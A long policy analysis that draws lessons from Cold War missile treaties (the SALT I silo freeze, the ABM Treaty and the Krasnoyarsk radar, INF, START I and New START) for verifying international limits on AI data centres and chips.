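The Heritage Foundation, a conservative research institute, criticized Soviet conduct under SALT I, but it doubted that Moscow would have risked installing 150 illegal missiles where satellites were sure to see them. It worried more that crews might be able to turn the control silos into launchers with little warning. It also pointed out that the State Department had not explained whether the Soviet Union had dismantled its old control facilities. These concerns are reasonable, but neither is evidence of a violation.

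Satellites had quickly detected the digging, but finding out what the holes were for took about four years, partly because the structures resembled launchers and partly because the United States waited so long to ask.

### Better missiles in the same silos

The freeze did less to limit what each silo could hold. Article IV of the Interim Agreement allowed modernisation, and both governments wanted to modernise.

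The best-known case is the Soviet SS-19, which had a volume of about 100 cubic metres, roughly 45 per cent more than the 69 cubic metres of the SS-11 it replaced. Yet American intelligence did not find that the Soviet Union had enlarged its silos beyond the permitted 10 to 15 per cent. The United States had announced in 1972 that it would regard a missile much larger than the SS-11 as heavy, which would have put the SS-19 under the ban on conversion. But this was another unilateral statement, as the Soviet delegation had refused to agree on a definition of a heavy missile.

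Graybeal explained that American negotiators had tried and failed to limit the volume of missiles, so they limited the dimensions of silos instead. They wanted to keep the much larger SS-9 out of silos built for the SS-11, and they succeeded. He added that nobody "should have dreamed" that the same rule would stop the SS-19. The United States raised the issue of the SS-19 in the commission early in 1975, but the discussion moved to the SALT II talks, where negotiators made that missile the upper limit for a light missile.

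A bigger missile could carry more warheads, and both sides were developing missiles whose warheads could strike separate targets. By May 1979 one type of ICBM had flown with ten warheads. A photograph of a silo would not show how many warheads the missile inside carried, and the freeze did not limit the number. SALT II would have limited each existing type of ICBM to the most warheads it had already carried in tests, and allowed each side only one new type. *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (2008) notes that the treaty still largely preserved the Soviet advantage in throw-weight, the payload that a missile can deliver. American critics of SALT II feared that Soviet missiles could destroy most American ICBMs in their silos.

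SALT II's limits on new missiles were easier to verify because upgrading the contents of a silo involved at least one step in the open, which matters for the comparison with AI. A government normally has to flight-test a new missile, and the other side can track the flight and record the signals the missile sends back to its engineers.

### A freeze on new data centres

Large data centres share several of the features that made the freeze work for silos. They usually take more than a year to build from the ground up, they need power and cooling equipment that is hard to hide, and they do not move once built. A government could probably see a new one well before it opened, although smaller sites would be harder to recognise.

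Negotiators would first have to decide what to do about unfinished buildings. If they copied the 1972 rule, owners could complete anything already under active construction. By Pew's count, the United States has about half as many data centres in development as in operation. If developers had all of them under construction by the cut-off date, the freeze would let the number of US data centres grow by about half. Developers would have a strong incentive to try, especially since they can build the shell of a data centre before they have any chips for it.

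A freeze on new buildings would also have to cover the conversion of old ones. In 2024 the AI company xAI installed 100,000 H100 chips in a former appliance factory in Memphis, Tennessee, and says it had the system running in 122 days. A ban on new construction would not have stopped this. SALT II addressed this problem for missiles by banning the conversion of other land-based missile launchers into ICBM launchers. A similar rule for AI would have to cover ordinary data centres, factories and perhaps warehouses, and there are far more of these than there were missile launchers.

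Even if negotiators solved both problems and no new site opened, owners could still replace the chips. The table shows the effect of this in a hall with 100 megawatts for its servers, excluding cooling. It uses NVIDIA's published figures for three generations of eight-chip server, covering each server's maximum power and its chips' peak speed in 16-bit arithmetic, which all three generations support.

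| Chip and year of announcement | Power per eight-chip server | Chips in the hall | Capacity in H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 (2020) | 6.5 kW | 123,000 | 39,000 |
| H100 (2022) | 10.2 kW | 78,000 | 78,000 |
| B200 (2024) | 14.3 kW | 56,000 | 127,000 |

In the last row, for example, 100,000 kilowatts divided by 14.3 gives just under 7,000 servers, or about 56,000 chips. A B200 has a peak speed of about 2,250 trillion operations a second and an H100 about 989 trillion, so each B200 counts as roughly 2.3 H100s.

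An owner who replaced A100s with B200s would have about 3.3 times the capacity with the same building and power supply. The number of chips would fall by more than half, so even an inspector who counted them could mistake the upgrade for a reduction. The B200 also does 8-bit arithmetic at about twice its 16-bit speed, so for training runs that can tolerate the lower precision, the gain over A100s running at 16 bits would be about 6.5 times.

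These are peak speeds, and real workloads achieve less. Some older halls would need new cooling, which satellites might see, because the B200 servers pack more power into each rack. But the new servers would take up about a quarter less rack space, and the hall would give off about as much heat as before. Apart from deliveries, which every data centre receives, there might be little to notice. This increase is also much larger than any the SS-19 achieved, at least by volume.

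The closest equivalent to the limit on silo dimensions would be a cap on each site's power supply. Both limit something a government can estimate from outside, in place of the contents it cares about. A power cap would stop an owner from adding more chips of the same kind, but it would not stop the upgrade in the table. A ban on more efficient chips would stop that upgrade, but chips have no equivalent of the flight test, so somebody would have to inspect the hall or track deliveries from the manufacturer to verify it.

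A freeze on both buildings and power would still have some value. The improvement from the A100 to the B200 is about 35 per cent a year, far slower than the growth companies have recently achieved by also building new sites. Better algorithms would add to this, and a freeze on buildings would not affect them. If the threefold yearly gain that Scher and colleagues cite is right, algorithms would contribute much more than the new chips.

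## Named sites for missile defence: the ABM Treaty

The freeze on silos kept missiles in place so that each side could count them. The ABM Treaty, signed on the same day as the freeze in May 1972, restricted where missile defences could be in order to limit what they could defend. If a data centre's location limited what its AI could do in the same way, a government could use a map to help judge how dangerous a rival's data centre was.

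### Two permitted areas, then one

Article I of the treaty bans a defence of the whole national territory, and also "a base for such a defense". Article III, in the text that the University of Minnesota Human Rights Library reproduces, bans every deployment of an ABM system except in two areas:

| | Area around the national capital | Area around an ICBM field |
|---|---|---|
| Radius | 150 km | 150 km |
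| Launchers | At most 100 | At most 100 |
| Interceptors at launch sites | At most 100 | At most 100 |
| ABM radars | Within at most six complexes, each a circle no more than 3 km across | Two large phased-array radars comparable to those already there or under construction in 1972, and at most 18 smaller radars |

Each circle covered about 71,000 square kilometres, so the two together took up less than 1 per cent of Soviet territory. The rest of the country had to be free of ABM launchers and radars, apart from test ranges, which could have 15 launchers in total. The parties also agreed in the *Agreed Statements, Common Understandings, and Unilateral Statements* (1972) to keep the centres of the two areas at least 1,300 kilometres apart, which left at least 1,000 kilometres between the edges and stopped a party from merging the two defences into a regional one.

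The treaty set detailed limits on radars because an interceptor is useless unless a radar can track the incoming warhead. The strictest limits applied to phased-array radars, which steer their beams electronically and can follow many objects at once. Negotiators defined a radar's "potential" as its average power in watts multiplied by its antenna area in square metres, and set a threshold of three million. A transmitting antenna of 30 by 40 metres reaches this at 2,500 watts, roughly the power of an electric kettle. Above the threshold, a party could build a phased-array radar only where the treaty allowed one, or for verifying agreements or tracking objects in space, and the space-tracking exception later caused much trouble.

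Two years later each party gave up one of its areas. Under the *Protocol to the Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems* (1974), in force from May 1976, the Soviet Union kept the area around Moscow and the United States kept the one around an ICBM field. Each could change its choice once, by dismantling its system and building in the other kind of area. It had to give notice before starting construction, and could give that notice only in the treaty's review years, which came every five years from October 1977.

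Neither side used this option. The United States had chosen the missile field at Grand Forks, North Dakota, and deactivated its defence there in 1976, according to NTI, an American organisation that works on nuclear risks. It never built one around Washington. Moscow still has a missile defence. *Early warning*, an online survey of Russian strategic systems, lists 68 short-range interceptors in 2026 and reports that Russia has removed 32 long-range ones. The two types together totalled 100, the most the treaty allowed.

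### How place limited what a defence could do

An interceptor has only minutes to reach a warhead once radar starts tracking it, so a launcher in 1972 could protect only a limited region around itself. Interceptors near Moscow might have saved the city from a small attack, but they could not have covered the whole Soviet Union. Each country could therefore still retaliate against the other. Both governments wanted to remain vulnerable in this way, and the proposed understanding against fortifying data centres has the same goal.

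This reasoning holds only if interceptors stay in place. Interceptors on trucks or ships could be moved to another region, and enough of them could defend a country without using any permitted area. Article V therefore banned ABM systems and components that were sea-based, air-based, space-based or mobile on land. The two delegations agreed that this ruled out launchers and radars that "were not permanent fixed types". The ban covered development and testing as well as deployment, so neither side could prepare a mobile defence and then produce it quickly.

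Other provisions limited what a party could do with the launchers and interceptors allowed at a site. Article V also banned launchers that could fire several interceptors at once or reload rapidly, and an agreed statement limited each interceptor to one independently guided warhead. Article VI barred the parties from giving other missiles, such as anti-aircraft missiles, the ability to stop strategic missiles. Without that rule, either government could have built an ABM system from the air defences it already had across the country.

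New technology made these definitions harder to apply. In 1985 the Reagan administration claimed that the treaty allowed it to develop and test space-based and mobile defences that used new physical principles, such as lasers. It still kept its own programme within the stricter reading, which the United States formally reaffirmed in 1993. Negotiators did not agree until 1997 on where short-range missile defence ended and ABM defence began. They permitted slower systems, with interceptor speeds of up to three kilometres a second, provided that nobody tested them against targets faster than five kilometres a second or with a range above 3,500 kilometres.

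### The radar near Krasnoyarsk

Article VI requires new early-warning radars to be on the edge of the country and face outward. A radar there can detect approaching missiles but is badly placed to track them down to targets behind it.

In September 1979 the Soviet government approved a new series of warning radars, including one at Yeniseysk, near the Siberian city of Krasnoyarsk. Podvig (2002) explains in *History and the Current Status of the Russian Early-Warning System* that this radar would have closed a gap in coverage to the north-east, the direction from which American submarines in the Pacific could fire.

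The obvious place for such a radar was further north. Michael Krepon's *Krasnoyarsk* (Arms Control Wonk, 2019) explains why the Soviet Union built inland instead, drawing on an account by two former Soviet experts, Aleksandr Savel'yev and Nikolay Detinov. A site that complied with the treaty, such as Norilsk in the Arctic, had brutal weather and no infrastructure for construction. After much internal debate, the defence minister, Dmitri Ustinov, and the General Staff chose the inland site, mainly because it was cheaper.

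American intelligence identified the radar in July 1983. From the progress of similar radars, a CIA report estimated that construction had been under way for two to two and a half years. Satellites had apparently missed the site all that time, or analysts had failed to recognise it, although the Los Angeles Times' *Puzzle at Krasnoyarsk* described the radar as 30 storeys tall. Analysts did better with silos, which they watched for in known missile fields. To find a single radar in the wrong place, they had to search the whole Soviet interior.

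The radar was plainly in the wrong place. It was about 750 kilometres from the nearest border, with Mongolia, and faced across about 4,000 kilometres of Soviet territory, including ICBM fields, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Switch Stance, Admit Treaty Violation* (1989).

Soviet officials replied that the station was for tracking objects in space. The answer was clever because the agreed statement on large phased-array radars exempted those used for space tracking, wherever they were built. It was also partly true, since Soviet planners, as Podvig explains, intended their warning radars to track satellites as well. An analyst could recognise a violation of the periphery rule from a photograph, but the exemption shifted the dispute to the radar's purpose, which is much harder to determine that way.

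The CIA compared the tilt of the radar's antenna faces with that of other Soviet radars and judged that the station was for early warning. Officials in the Defense Department feared that it would support a territorial defence. The New York Times' *C.I.A. Says New Radar in Siberia Is 'Potentially Quite Vulnerable'* (1986) quotes Richard Perle, an Assistant Secretary of Defense, who said that such radars "constitute the foundation" of any such defence. The radar was illegal on either view, so the United States could demand its removal without first settling what it was for.

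A CIA report from June 1986 identified both the gap in coverage and the wish to save money, and it seems to have been right. Hoffman (2010) published the report alongside Soviet documents in *The Glasnost tours*. In December 1986 Vitaly Katayev, a Communist Party official who worked on defence, conceded in an internal note that the radar "indeed contradicts" Article VI because its antenna faced the interior (Katayev, 1986).

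The Soviet government took almost three more years to admit the violation publicly. In September 1987 it let a group of American congressmen, scientists and journalists visit the site, where they took over 1,000 photographs. A month later it offered to suspend construction for a year, but Secretary of State George Shultz insisted that the Soviets dismantle the radar. In 1988 a Soviet negotiator suggested that the two countries run it together, and Moscow transferred it to the Soviet Academy of Sciences. The Americans rejected both alternatives. They wanted the Soviets to take down the transmitter and receiver buildings and destroy the foundations, according to the US State Department's *Editorial Note* on the period.

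The two sides could not agree on a joint statement when they reviewed the treaty in August 1988. The United States' *Unilateral Statement Following ABM Treaty Review* (1988) stressed that such radars take years to build and refused any further strategic arms agreement while this radar remained. The USSR delegation (1988) repeated that the station was for tracking space objects and complained that the Americans were demanding the removal of a radar that did not yet exist.

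The refusal to sign anything else probably had more effect than the treaty's own procedures, since Mikhail Gorbachev wanted an agreement on strategic missiles. On 23 October 1989 his foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, told the Soviet parliament that the Krasnoyarsk radar station "directly and openly violated the ABM treaty". He claimed the leadership had needed time to learn the whole truth. Hoffman finds this dubious because Shevardnadze had signed a memorandum on the radar in November 1987. The memorandum, *Considerations on issues relating to “violations” of the ABM Treaty*, comes close to conceding the violation, because after discussing Krasnoyarsk it dismisses "all other" American accusations as untrue.

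The radar never operated. Podvig thinks the resulting gap was not serious, because the only American missiles that could exploit it were unsuited to a disarming first strike. Since the treaty ended, Russia has put a newer warning radar into service at Yeniseysk.

### Complaints about American radars

The 1987 memorandum also set out a Soviet complaint. The United States had put a large phased-array radar into operation at Thule in Greenland and was starting another at Fylingdales in England. Neither place is on the periphery of American territory. The US government replied that it was only modernising warning radars that had long been there.

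The text gives each side some support. Article VI restricts the radars that a party deploys "in the future", so the old stations could stay, and the treaty generally allows modernisation. But the new radars were far more capable and, according to the memorandum, similar to ABM radars. This raised the question of whether a new radar on an old site counts as a new deployment, as had happened with the SS-19 in an old silo. Fylingdales raised a further problem. *Reagan’s brolly; Gorbachev’s Galoshes*, a 1986 newspaper article, reported that its new radar would look in all directions, and such a radar does not obviously face outward.

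Moscow repeatedly offered to trade Krasnoyarsk for restraint at the other two sites. The American delegation to the 1988 review had instructions to reject any such trade, according to the US State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1981–1988*. Time's *A report on arms infractions* observed that the Soviets could also question American radars in Georgia and Texas.

In 2000 the two sides swapped arguments. Russia complained about Globus-2, a radar under construction at Vardø in northern Norway, and the United States said it was for tracking objects in space. Russia replied that it had been used in American ABM tests.

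### How the treaty ended

By the late 1990s the United States wanted a defence against a small number of missiles from countries such as North Korea. In January 2000 the Clinton administration proposed an amendment to the treaty that would have let each party defend its whole territory against a limited attack, with 100 interceptors in a single deployment area. The American area would have been in Alaska, and existing warning radars could have helped guide its interceptors.

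This proposal undermines the idea that a single site can defend only the area around it. With longer-range interceptors and a wider radar network, one site could cover a whole country. The cap of 100 interceptors, much more than the location, would have kept the American system from stopping a full Russian attack.

Russia refused to amend the treaty. On 13 December 2001 President George W. Bush gave the six months' notice that Article XV required, and the treaty ended on 13 June 2002. A day later his deputy defence secretary announced that the United States would build interceptor silos in Alaska.

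### Place and function in a data centre

Location limits a data centre even less than it would have limited the interceptors in Alaska. An interceptor has to fly to its target, while a model's answer travels over a network, so a data centre in North Dakota can help or harm people in Jakarta about as easily as people in Fargo. Light in optical fibre covers about 200,000 kilometres a second, so a question and its answer together spend about a tenth of a second travelling between a user and a data centre 10,000 kilometres away. A model often takes longer than that to produce its first sentence.

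A delay of a tenth of a second may be too long for some uses, such as controlling a fast vehicle, but an owner who needs a quicker response can usually copy the finished model to a computer near the user. Article V prevented the equivalent in missile defence by banning mobile interceptors. An AI agreement would need to ban moving copies of models, which are far easier to hide than a truck-mounted launcher.

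A rule about a site's connections would work more like the periphery rule, because it would limit what the site could do. Inspectors could, for example, check that a data centre's outside links were too slow for it to join other sites in a large training run but fast enough to answer users' questions. However, satellites could not check this, and the data centre could be anywhere.

### Would a cap on each site help?

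Article III also capped each circular deployment area at 100 interceptors, and negotiators might similarly cap the computing capacity at each AI site. The MIRI draft treaty bans training runs above 10²⁴ operations, which 10,000 H100s running at half their peak 8-bit speed would reach in about 28 hours. To keep a site from reaching that total within a year, the cap would have to be about 32 H100s, or four ordinary servers. An agreement that banned only runs above 10²⁶ operations could allow about 3,200 H100s per site.

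Even so, a cap limits training only if the sites work separately. Two ABM areas were too far apart to combine easily. But 1,300 kilometres between two data centres delays a signal by less than a hundredth of a second, and the owner can reduce the traffic between them by exchanging updates less often. How well this works depends much more on the links and the training method than on the distance.

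The parties could close this gap by also limiting the number of sites, as the ABM Treaty did. But fixing both the number of sites and the capacity at each amounts to limiting the country's total capacity. Such a limit might be worth agreeing on, and declared sites would help inspectors count capacity towards it. The restraint on AI would then come from the total, whichever places the parties chose.

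A low cap on each site would also conflict with chip consolidation, which is supposed to reduce the number of sites that inspectors have to visit. A country with five million H100-equivalents would need at least 500 sites under a cap of 10,000, and more than 1,500 under a cap of 3,200.

### Exemptions and delay

The Krasnoyarsk case is a reason for negotiators to be careful with exemptions, even where AI siting rules only help inspectors count. If a treaty exempted data centres used for medical research or inference, the owner of an undeclared site could claim it served one of those purposes, much as Soviet officials claimed Krasnoyarsk was for space tracking. The claim might even be partly true, because the same chips can do permitted and banned work on the same day.

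Delay would also be more dangerous with AI. Shevardnadze admitted the Krasnoyarsk violation more than six years after the radar was discovered, but the radar was still unfinished, so the long dispute did the United States little military harm. xAI says it had 100,000 H100s running in Memphis within 122 days. At the speed assumed above, that many chips would pass the MIRI draft's limit in under three hours.

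## Deployment areas for missiles that move: INF and START I

When the ABM Treaty banned mobile launchers for missile defence, the Soviet Union was already developing offensive missiles that moved on trucks. These missiles can survive an attack that would destroy a silo because the attacker does not know where they are. That also makes them hard for a treaty partner to count. The State Department's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty (INF Treaty)* describes the Soviet SS-20, which carried three warheads up to 5,000 kilometres, as accurate, mobile and "capable of being concealed and rapidly redeployed".

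The INF Treaty of 1987 abolished a whole class of missiles, so it needed siting rules only until those missiles were destroyed. START I let both sides keep mobile ICBMs, which meant its siting rules had to work for as long as the treaty lasted.

### The INF Treaty's interim rules

The INF Treaty gave each side three years to destroy its ground-launched missiles with ranges between 1,000 and 5,500 kilometres, and 18 months to destroy those with ranges between 500 and 1,000 (Reagan Library, 1987). After 29 months, each side's remaining longer-range missiles could carry no more than 200 warheads, which for the SS-20 meant 66 missiles. Each government therefore had to count the other's remaining missiles as well as watch the destruction.

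Until it was destroyed, a longer-range missile had to be in a deployment area, at a support facility such as a storage depot, or in transit between them. A deployment area was a region where the missiles and their launchers could operate, and it contained one or more operating bases where they normally stayed. The two governments listed all these places when they signed. Afterwards, neither could add a deployment area or change the boundaries of an existing one.

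The treaty did not set a maximum size for these areas. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Memorandum of Understanding Regarding the Establishment of the Data Base*, the parties defined each area by coordinates joined by straight lines or by landmarks such as rivers, railways and national borders. The first American area was in West Germany, and its northern edge was the 51st parallel, roughly the latitude of Cologne.

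A missile in transit had to arrive within 25 days. The owner then had 48 hours to report the journey and list where the missile had been, at intervals of no more than four days. The other side could therefore first learn of a journey 27 days after it began. This was too late to help it decide where to point a satellite, though the report could still explain a truck that a satellite had already photographed.

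When a government withdrew missiles from a deployment area for destruction, it had to send complete units, which for the SS-20 meant a regiment of two or three battalions. This presumably made checking easier, since it is simpler to confirm that a base is empty than that it is half-empty.

The owner could still hide missiles inside a deployment area. The treaty banned concealment that impeded verification, but exempted normal training, maintenance and operations there, including the use of shelters. Inspectors could visit the operating bases but had no right to search the surrounding countryside. This was tolerable because it would last only three years. After that, a single missile anywhere would be a violation, so nobody would need to count them.

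One provision of the INF Treaty foreshadowed START I. The treaty did not ban the SS-25, a Soviet road-mobile ICBM, because its range was too long. But its first stage closely resembled that of the banned SS-20, so the Soviets could plausibly hide SS-20s at SS-25 bases. Six times a year, the United States could name an SS-25 base and request a display. Soviet crews then had six hours to open the shelter roofs and bring the missiles out on their launchers, where satellites could see them.

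### Article VI of START I

START I restricted the location of mobile launchers because their mobility made it difficult to verify how many there were, according to the official American commentary on the treaty (Federation of American Scientists copy). Article VI restricts their location by putting small areas inside a large one (State Department, *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics*).

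The smaller area, called the restricted area, is where road-mobile launchers are based. It can cover at most five square kilometres, equivalent to a circle about 2.5 kilometres across, and hold at most ten deployed launchers, all for the same type of missile. Its shelters must not have room for more launchers than the owner has declared for that area, so the owner would have to leave an eleventh launcher in the open or keep it somewhere else.

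Every restricted area must be inside a deployment area of at most 125,000 square kilometres, slightly smaller than England. Deployment areas cannot overlap, and each can contain only one missile base, though a base may include several restricted areas. The commentary says that neither side planned more than one base per area anyway, and that the rule avoided arguments about which base a launcher belonged to. Article VI does not limit the number of deployment areas.

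A launcher may leave its restricted area for only a few reasons, which the State Department's *Terms and Their Definitions* and the treaty's later articles set out:

- On a routine movement, it goes out for training, maintenance or testing and returns to the same restricted area. It has to stay inside the deployment area, but the owner need not announce the trip, and any number of road-mobile launchers may be out at once.
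- On a relocation, it moves one way to another declared facility, which may be outside the deployment area. The owner announces the start and the end, and has 25 days to complete the move.
- In an exercise dispersal, launchers leave a base together to practise for war. They stay inside the deployment area and return within 30 days. Each side may hold no more than two such exercises in any two calendar years.
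- In an operational dispersal, presumably during a crisis, they may go anywhere on national territory for as long as the owner likes.

Rail-mobile missiles needed different rules, because a missile train on a routine movement could use the whole railway network. START I therefore allowed each side to have no more than half of its rail-mobile launchers on routine movements at once, and no more than 20 per cent, or five if that was greater, away for relocation.

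The rest of the time the trains had to be in rail garrisons, and each side could have up to seven. A garrison could have at most two entrances and five parking sites, and no track inside it could be more than 20 kilometres from an entrance. Trains for the same type of missile also had to have the same arrangement of cars so that satellites could recognise them. Some exceptions applied while the trains were travelling.

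### Fleets of 20 and 300 launchers

For road-mobile launchers, the relocation limit was 15 per cent of the deployed fleet or five launchers, whichever was greater. The table applies this and two other limits to a small fleet and to a fleet of 300 launchers, close to the number of SS-25s the Soviet Union had in 1990.

| | 20 launchers | 300 launchers |
|---|---|---|
| Fewest restricted areas that could hold them | 2 | 30 |
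| Greatest total size of that many restricted areas | 10 sq km | 150 sq km |
| Most launchers away for relocation at once | 5 (25% of the fleet) | 45 (15%) |
| Most launchers that one display request could cover | 2 | 30 |

The minimum of five matters for fleets of up to 33 launchers. Without it, a party with 20 launchers could have relocated only three at a time, so moving a unit of ten to a new base would have been slow. The minimum allowed that party to have a quarter of its fleet on the road at once, possibly outside any deployment area. The larger fleet could have a smaller percentage on the road but nine times as many launchers, and 45 missing launchers would matter much more to the other side than five.

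The last row comes from Article XII, which carried over the INF Treaty's open display. A single request could cover only restricted areas that together held no more than 10 per cent of the owner's launchers. Read literally, this would have exempted an owner with 20 launchers in two full restricted areas, because each area held half the fleet. The rule worked properly only for fleets of about 100 or more launchers, or for owners who spread their launchers thinly.

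### How the other side checked the count

Because routine movements were unlimited and unannounced, a photograph of a restricted area proved little. If the owner had declared ten launchers there and a satellite image showed seven, the other three might be out on training. A cheating owner might also have 13 launchers and always keep some in the forest. START I had several other rules to make hiding extra launchers harder.

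Either side could request up to seven open displays a year, but no more than two at the same base. The owner then had 12 hours to open the shelter roofs and move the launchers beside the shelters or halfway out of them. The display lasted until 18 hours after the request. Twelve hours was long enough to drive a surplus launcher out of the restricted area, so a display showed only that the area was not over its limit that day. To hide a permanent surplus, the owner would have had to move launchers out repeatedly without satellites detecting the traffic.

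The inspection after an exercise dispersal was stricter. During the exercise, the other side could not inspect the bases involved or ask for displays there. Afterwards, the launchers had to return to their restricted areas, except any the owner accounted for separately, and inspectors could visit up to 40 per cent of the bases. They added the launchers they found to those that had not yet returned, and the total could not exceed the number declared for the base. The owner therefore could not explain a missing launcher by saying it was out on training.

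Each missile for a mobile launcher also had to have a unique identifier, which was its production serial number, or a copy of it, that the owner applied with its own technology. If inspectors saw ten missiles at one base in March and ten at another in April, they could use the identifiers to tell whether there were 20 missiles or the same ten. A missile whose number was missing from the records would be evidence of a violation even if the total looked right.

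The treaty also kept spare missiles away from launchers. Factories, depots and repair shops for a type of missile had to be at least 100 kilometres from the bases and deployment areas of its mobile launchers. Test ranges, which could legally hold many spare missiles, had to be at least 100 kilometres from every missile base and deployment area. According to the commentary, these distances were mostly meant to hinder rapid reload, which for a mobile launcher meant reloading in less than four hours.

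A truck can cover 100 kilometres in four hours, so the distance alone would not have prevented this. But it added time and put the spare missile on a public road, where somebody might see it. Other rules limited each side to 250 spare missiles for its mobile launchers, and to two of each type at a base's maintenance facility.

The negotiators exempted some existing sites from the separation rule, including two Soviet depots and a training facility at Plesetsk. These exemptions were safer than the ABM Treaty's exemption for space-tracking radars because they covered named places, so neither side could use them to justify a new site.

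During an operational dispersal, a government could suspend most of its notifications and refuse all inspections and displays. Inspections resumed four days after it announced that the dispersal had ended, and the other side could request up to two extra displays in the following month. The exception was very wide, but neither government would have agreed to let the other count its missiles just when it feared an attack on them.

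### An area to count in and an area to hide in

START I restricted concealment much less where mobile missiles were based. Its general ban did not apply to cover or concealment practices at ICBM bases and in deployment areas. The site diagrams that the two governments exchanged also gave less detail about mobile missiles. According to the State Department's *Annex J to the MOU*, the governments had to mark the location of every silo, but only had to give a name, a reference point and an approximate boundary for a restricted area.

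A restricted area under Article VI is small enough to fit in one satellite photograph, but also small enough for one nuclear warhead to destroy everything in it. A deployment area is 25,000 times as large, which makes the launchers in it much harder to destroy. If a warhead disabled any launcher within three kilometres, an attacker who did not know where the launchers were would need about 4,400 warheads to cover a single deployment area. START I allowed each side only 4,900 on all its ballistic missiles. If the radius were five kilometres, the attacker would still need about 1,600, far too many to use against a few dozen launchers.

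The owner therefore had a force that could survive if it left its garrisons in time, but had to accept some vulnerability to a surprise attack. The other side could count the launchers as long as they were usually in their garrisons, knowing it would lose that count in a crisis.

The outer boundary also helped the other side recognize violations. A Soviet deployment area covered at most about half of one per cent of the country. If a satellite photographed a launcher outside the declared areas and facilities, and no relocation or operational dispersal was under way, the launcher was not allowed to be there. Analysts still had to find the launcher, but they no longer had to judge whether its location was permitted.

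### What New START kept and dropped

New START, which entered into force in 2011, still assigned deployed mobile launchers to declared bases and kept notifications and inspections. It extended unique identifiers to all ICBMs, submarine-launched missiles and heavy bombers, but dropped the size limits on restricted areas and deployment areas, the limits on relocation, and the open displays. Since the United States had never deployed a mobile ICBM, the dropped rules had in practice restricted only Moscow, which probably made them hard to retain.

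New START also limited only launchers and the missiles in them, not spare missiles, and critics objected most to this omission. Shortly after the signing, Christopher Ford, a former State Department official, argued in *Does “New START” Fumble Reloads and Rail-Mobile ICBMs?* (2010) that a Russian mobile launcher could legally have any number of nuclear-armed reloads following it around. He was less worried about silos, because their locations were probably known and an enemy would watch them closely.

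Ford also noticed that the treaty defined a mobile launcher as one mounted on a "self-propelled device". A railway car needs a locomotive to move it, so rail-mobile launchers might not be limited at all. In the worst case, a government could keep such launchers and their missiles apart and be only hours from a large, lawful breakout. He presented this reading as tentative and invited corrections.

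His point about reloads seems right, and START I had addressed that risk by limiting spare missiles to 250 and setting separation distances. His point about railways was more of a drafting problem. When the US Senate approved New START in December 2010, it recorded its understanding that rail-mobile missiles and launchers would count toward the treaty's limits, and Russia did not deploy any while the treaty was in force.

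### An equivalent for chips

The MIRI draft treats AI chips roughly as START I treated mobile missiles, with a declared building in place of the restricted area. The building would be easier to check in one respect, because chips work best when they stay in their racks, whereas launchers had to go out for training. An inspector who found a tenth of the chips missing could therefore demand an explanation at once.

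The deployment area is harder to apply to AI compute. Some chip owners fear attack, as missile crews did, but a working data centre is hard to hide. A government that wanted to keep 100 megawatts' worth of chips in one of ten declared halls, without revealing which, would have to build all ten with full power and cooling. Even then, the heat from the hall in use would reveal it to an infrared satellite. START I banned the missile version of this scheme, in which crews would have moved one missile among many silos.

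Many owners would care more about hiding what their chips are doing than where they are. START I limited the number of launchers while leaving each launcher's position in the forest secret. An agreement that limited only the number of chips could similarly let inspectors count them without learning anything about the work. An agreement that limits training runs, as the MIRI draft does, cannot keep the work entirely private, because inspectors have to tell a banned run from a permitted one.

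Of the supporting rules, serial numbers would be as useful for chips as they were for missiles, but an open display would be no use for a data centre. Inspectors could pick numbers at random from the register and ask to see those chips. If the owner had diverted 1 per cent of the stock, a sample of 300 would have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one missing chip.

A much smaller diversion would still be dangerous. At the speed assumed in earlier sections, 1,000 H100s could pass the draft's limit of 10²⁴ operations in about 12 days. To have the same chance of noticing that 1,000 chips were missing from a stock of five million, inspectors would have to check about 15,000. They would also have to finish before the owner could move chips from one site to fill the gaps at another.

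An AI agreement could copy START I's separation of missiles from launchers by keeping spare chips away from halls with unused power. Distance would help less than it did with missiles, because a lorry can cover 100 kilometres in an hour or two, which adds little to the weeks usually needed to install thousands of chips. A limit on the empty halls themselves would help more, and would resemble the rule that shelters in a restricted area could not have room for extra launchers.

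An AI agreement would need much tighter limits on relocation than START I's. Fifteen per cent of five million chips would allow 750,000 to be moving at once, and about 460 H100s could reach the draft's limit within the 25 days that START I allowed for a move. The chips can't run on a lorry, but somebody could prepare a hall along the way and run them there. The agreement would therefore need a fixed and fairly low limit on the number of chips that can be in transit without inspectors present. While governments were consolidating their chips, they could also follow the INF Treaty and move complete clusters, so that inspectors would only have to confirm that the old room was empty.

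An exception for crises would be the hardest provision to copy for AI compute. After an operational dispersal, the missiles returned and inspectors could count them as before, so a temporary gap in verification did limited damage. In the four days that START I allowed before inspections resumed, 10,000 H100s could perform more than three times as many operations as the draft permits for a training run. The inspectors would find every chip still in its rack, but the owner could already have copied the finished model elsewhere.

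## Facility lists, notices and inspections

START I's limits on bases and deployment areas depended on a list of facilities, which went out of date whenever a side opened a depot or moved a missile. The treaty therefore required each side to report changes by fixed deadlines and let the other send inspectors to check the list against what was there. Suppose, for example, that Russia had a base with 27 SS-25 missiles on road-mobile launchers, divided among three restricted areas.

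### Putting a base on the list

The base would first appear in the Memorandum of Understanding, the treaty's database, which gave the number of missiles and launchers at each facility on 1 September 1990. Within 30 days of the signing in July 1991, the owner also had to hand over scale drawings of the base, its maintenance facility and each restricted area. Annex J to the memorandum, in the U.S. State Department's text, required the drawings to show every building meant for missiles or launchers and large enough to hold them, unless its doors were too small for them. Coordinates were normally accurate to about a kilometre. If two places within that distance of each other looked alike, the other side could ask how to tell them apart, and the owner had 15 days to answer.

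Either government could publish the numbers from 1990, but not the other side's coordinates or drawings without its consent.

Disputes over the site diagrams could be minor. At Bershet', a Russian base for rail-mobile missiles, the diagram left out some rail spurs. The U.S. State Department's *Supplemental Documents* record that the United States dropped its questions on the understanding that nobody would keep missiles or their support equipment on those spurs.

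An owner that wanted to redraw a boundary to exclude a building had to clear the building, explain what would happen to it, and get the agreement of the Joint Compliance and Inspection Commission, where the parties settled such questions.

### Deadlines for notices

START I entered into force in December 1994. From then on, the owner of the base had to send notices by the deadlines in the U.S. State Department's *Protocol on Notifications*:

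| Event | When the notice was due |
|---|---|
| Treaty enters into force | Within 30 days, with complete data and the identifier of every missile for mobile launchers |
| Six-month period ends | Within 30 days, with updated data |
| Listed data change | Within 5 days, unless another deadline applies |
| New facility opens, or a facility changes function | 30 days before |
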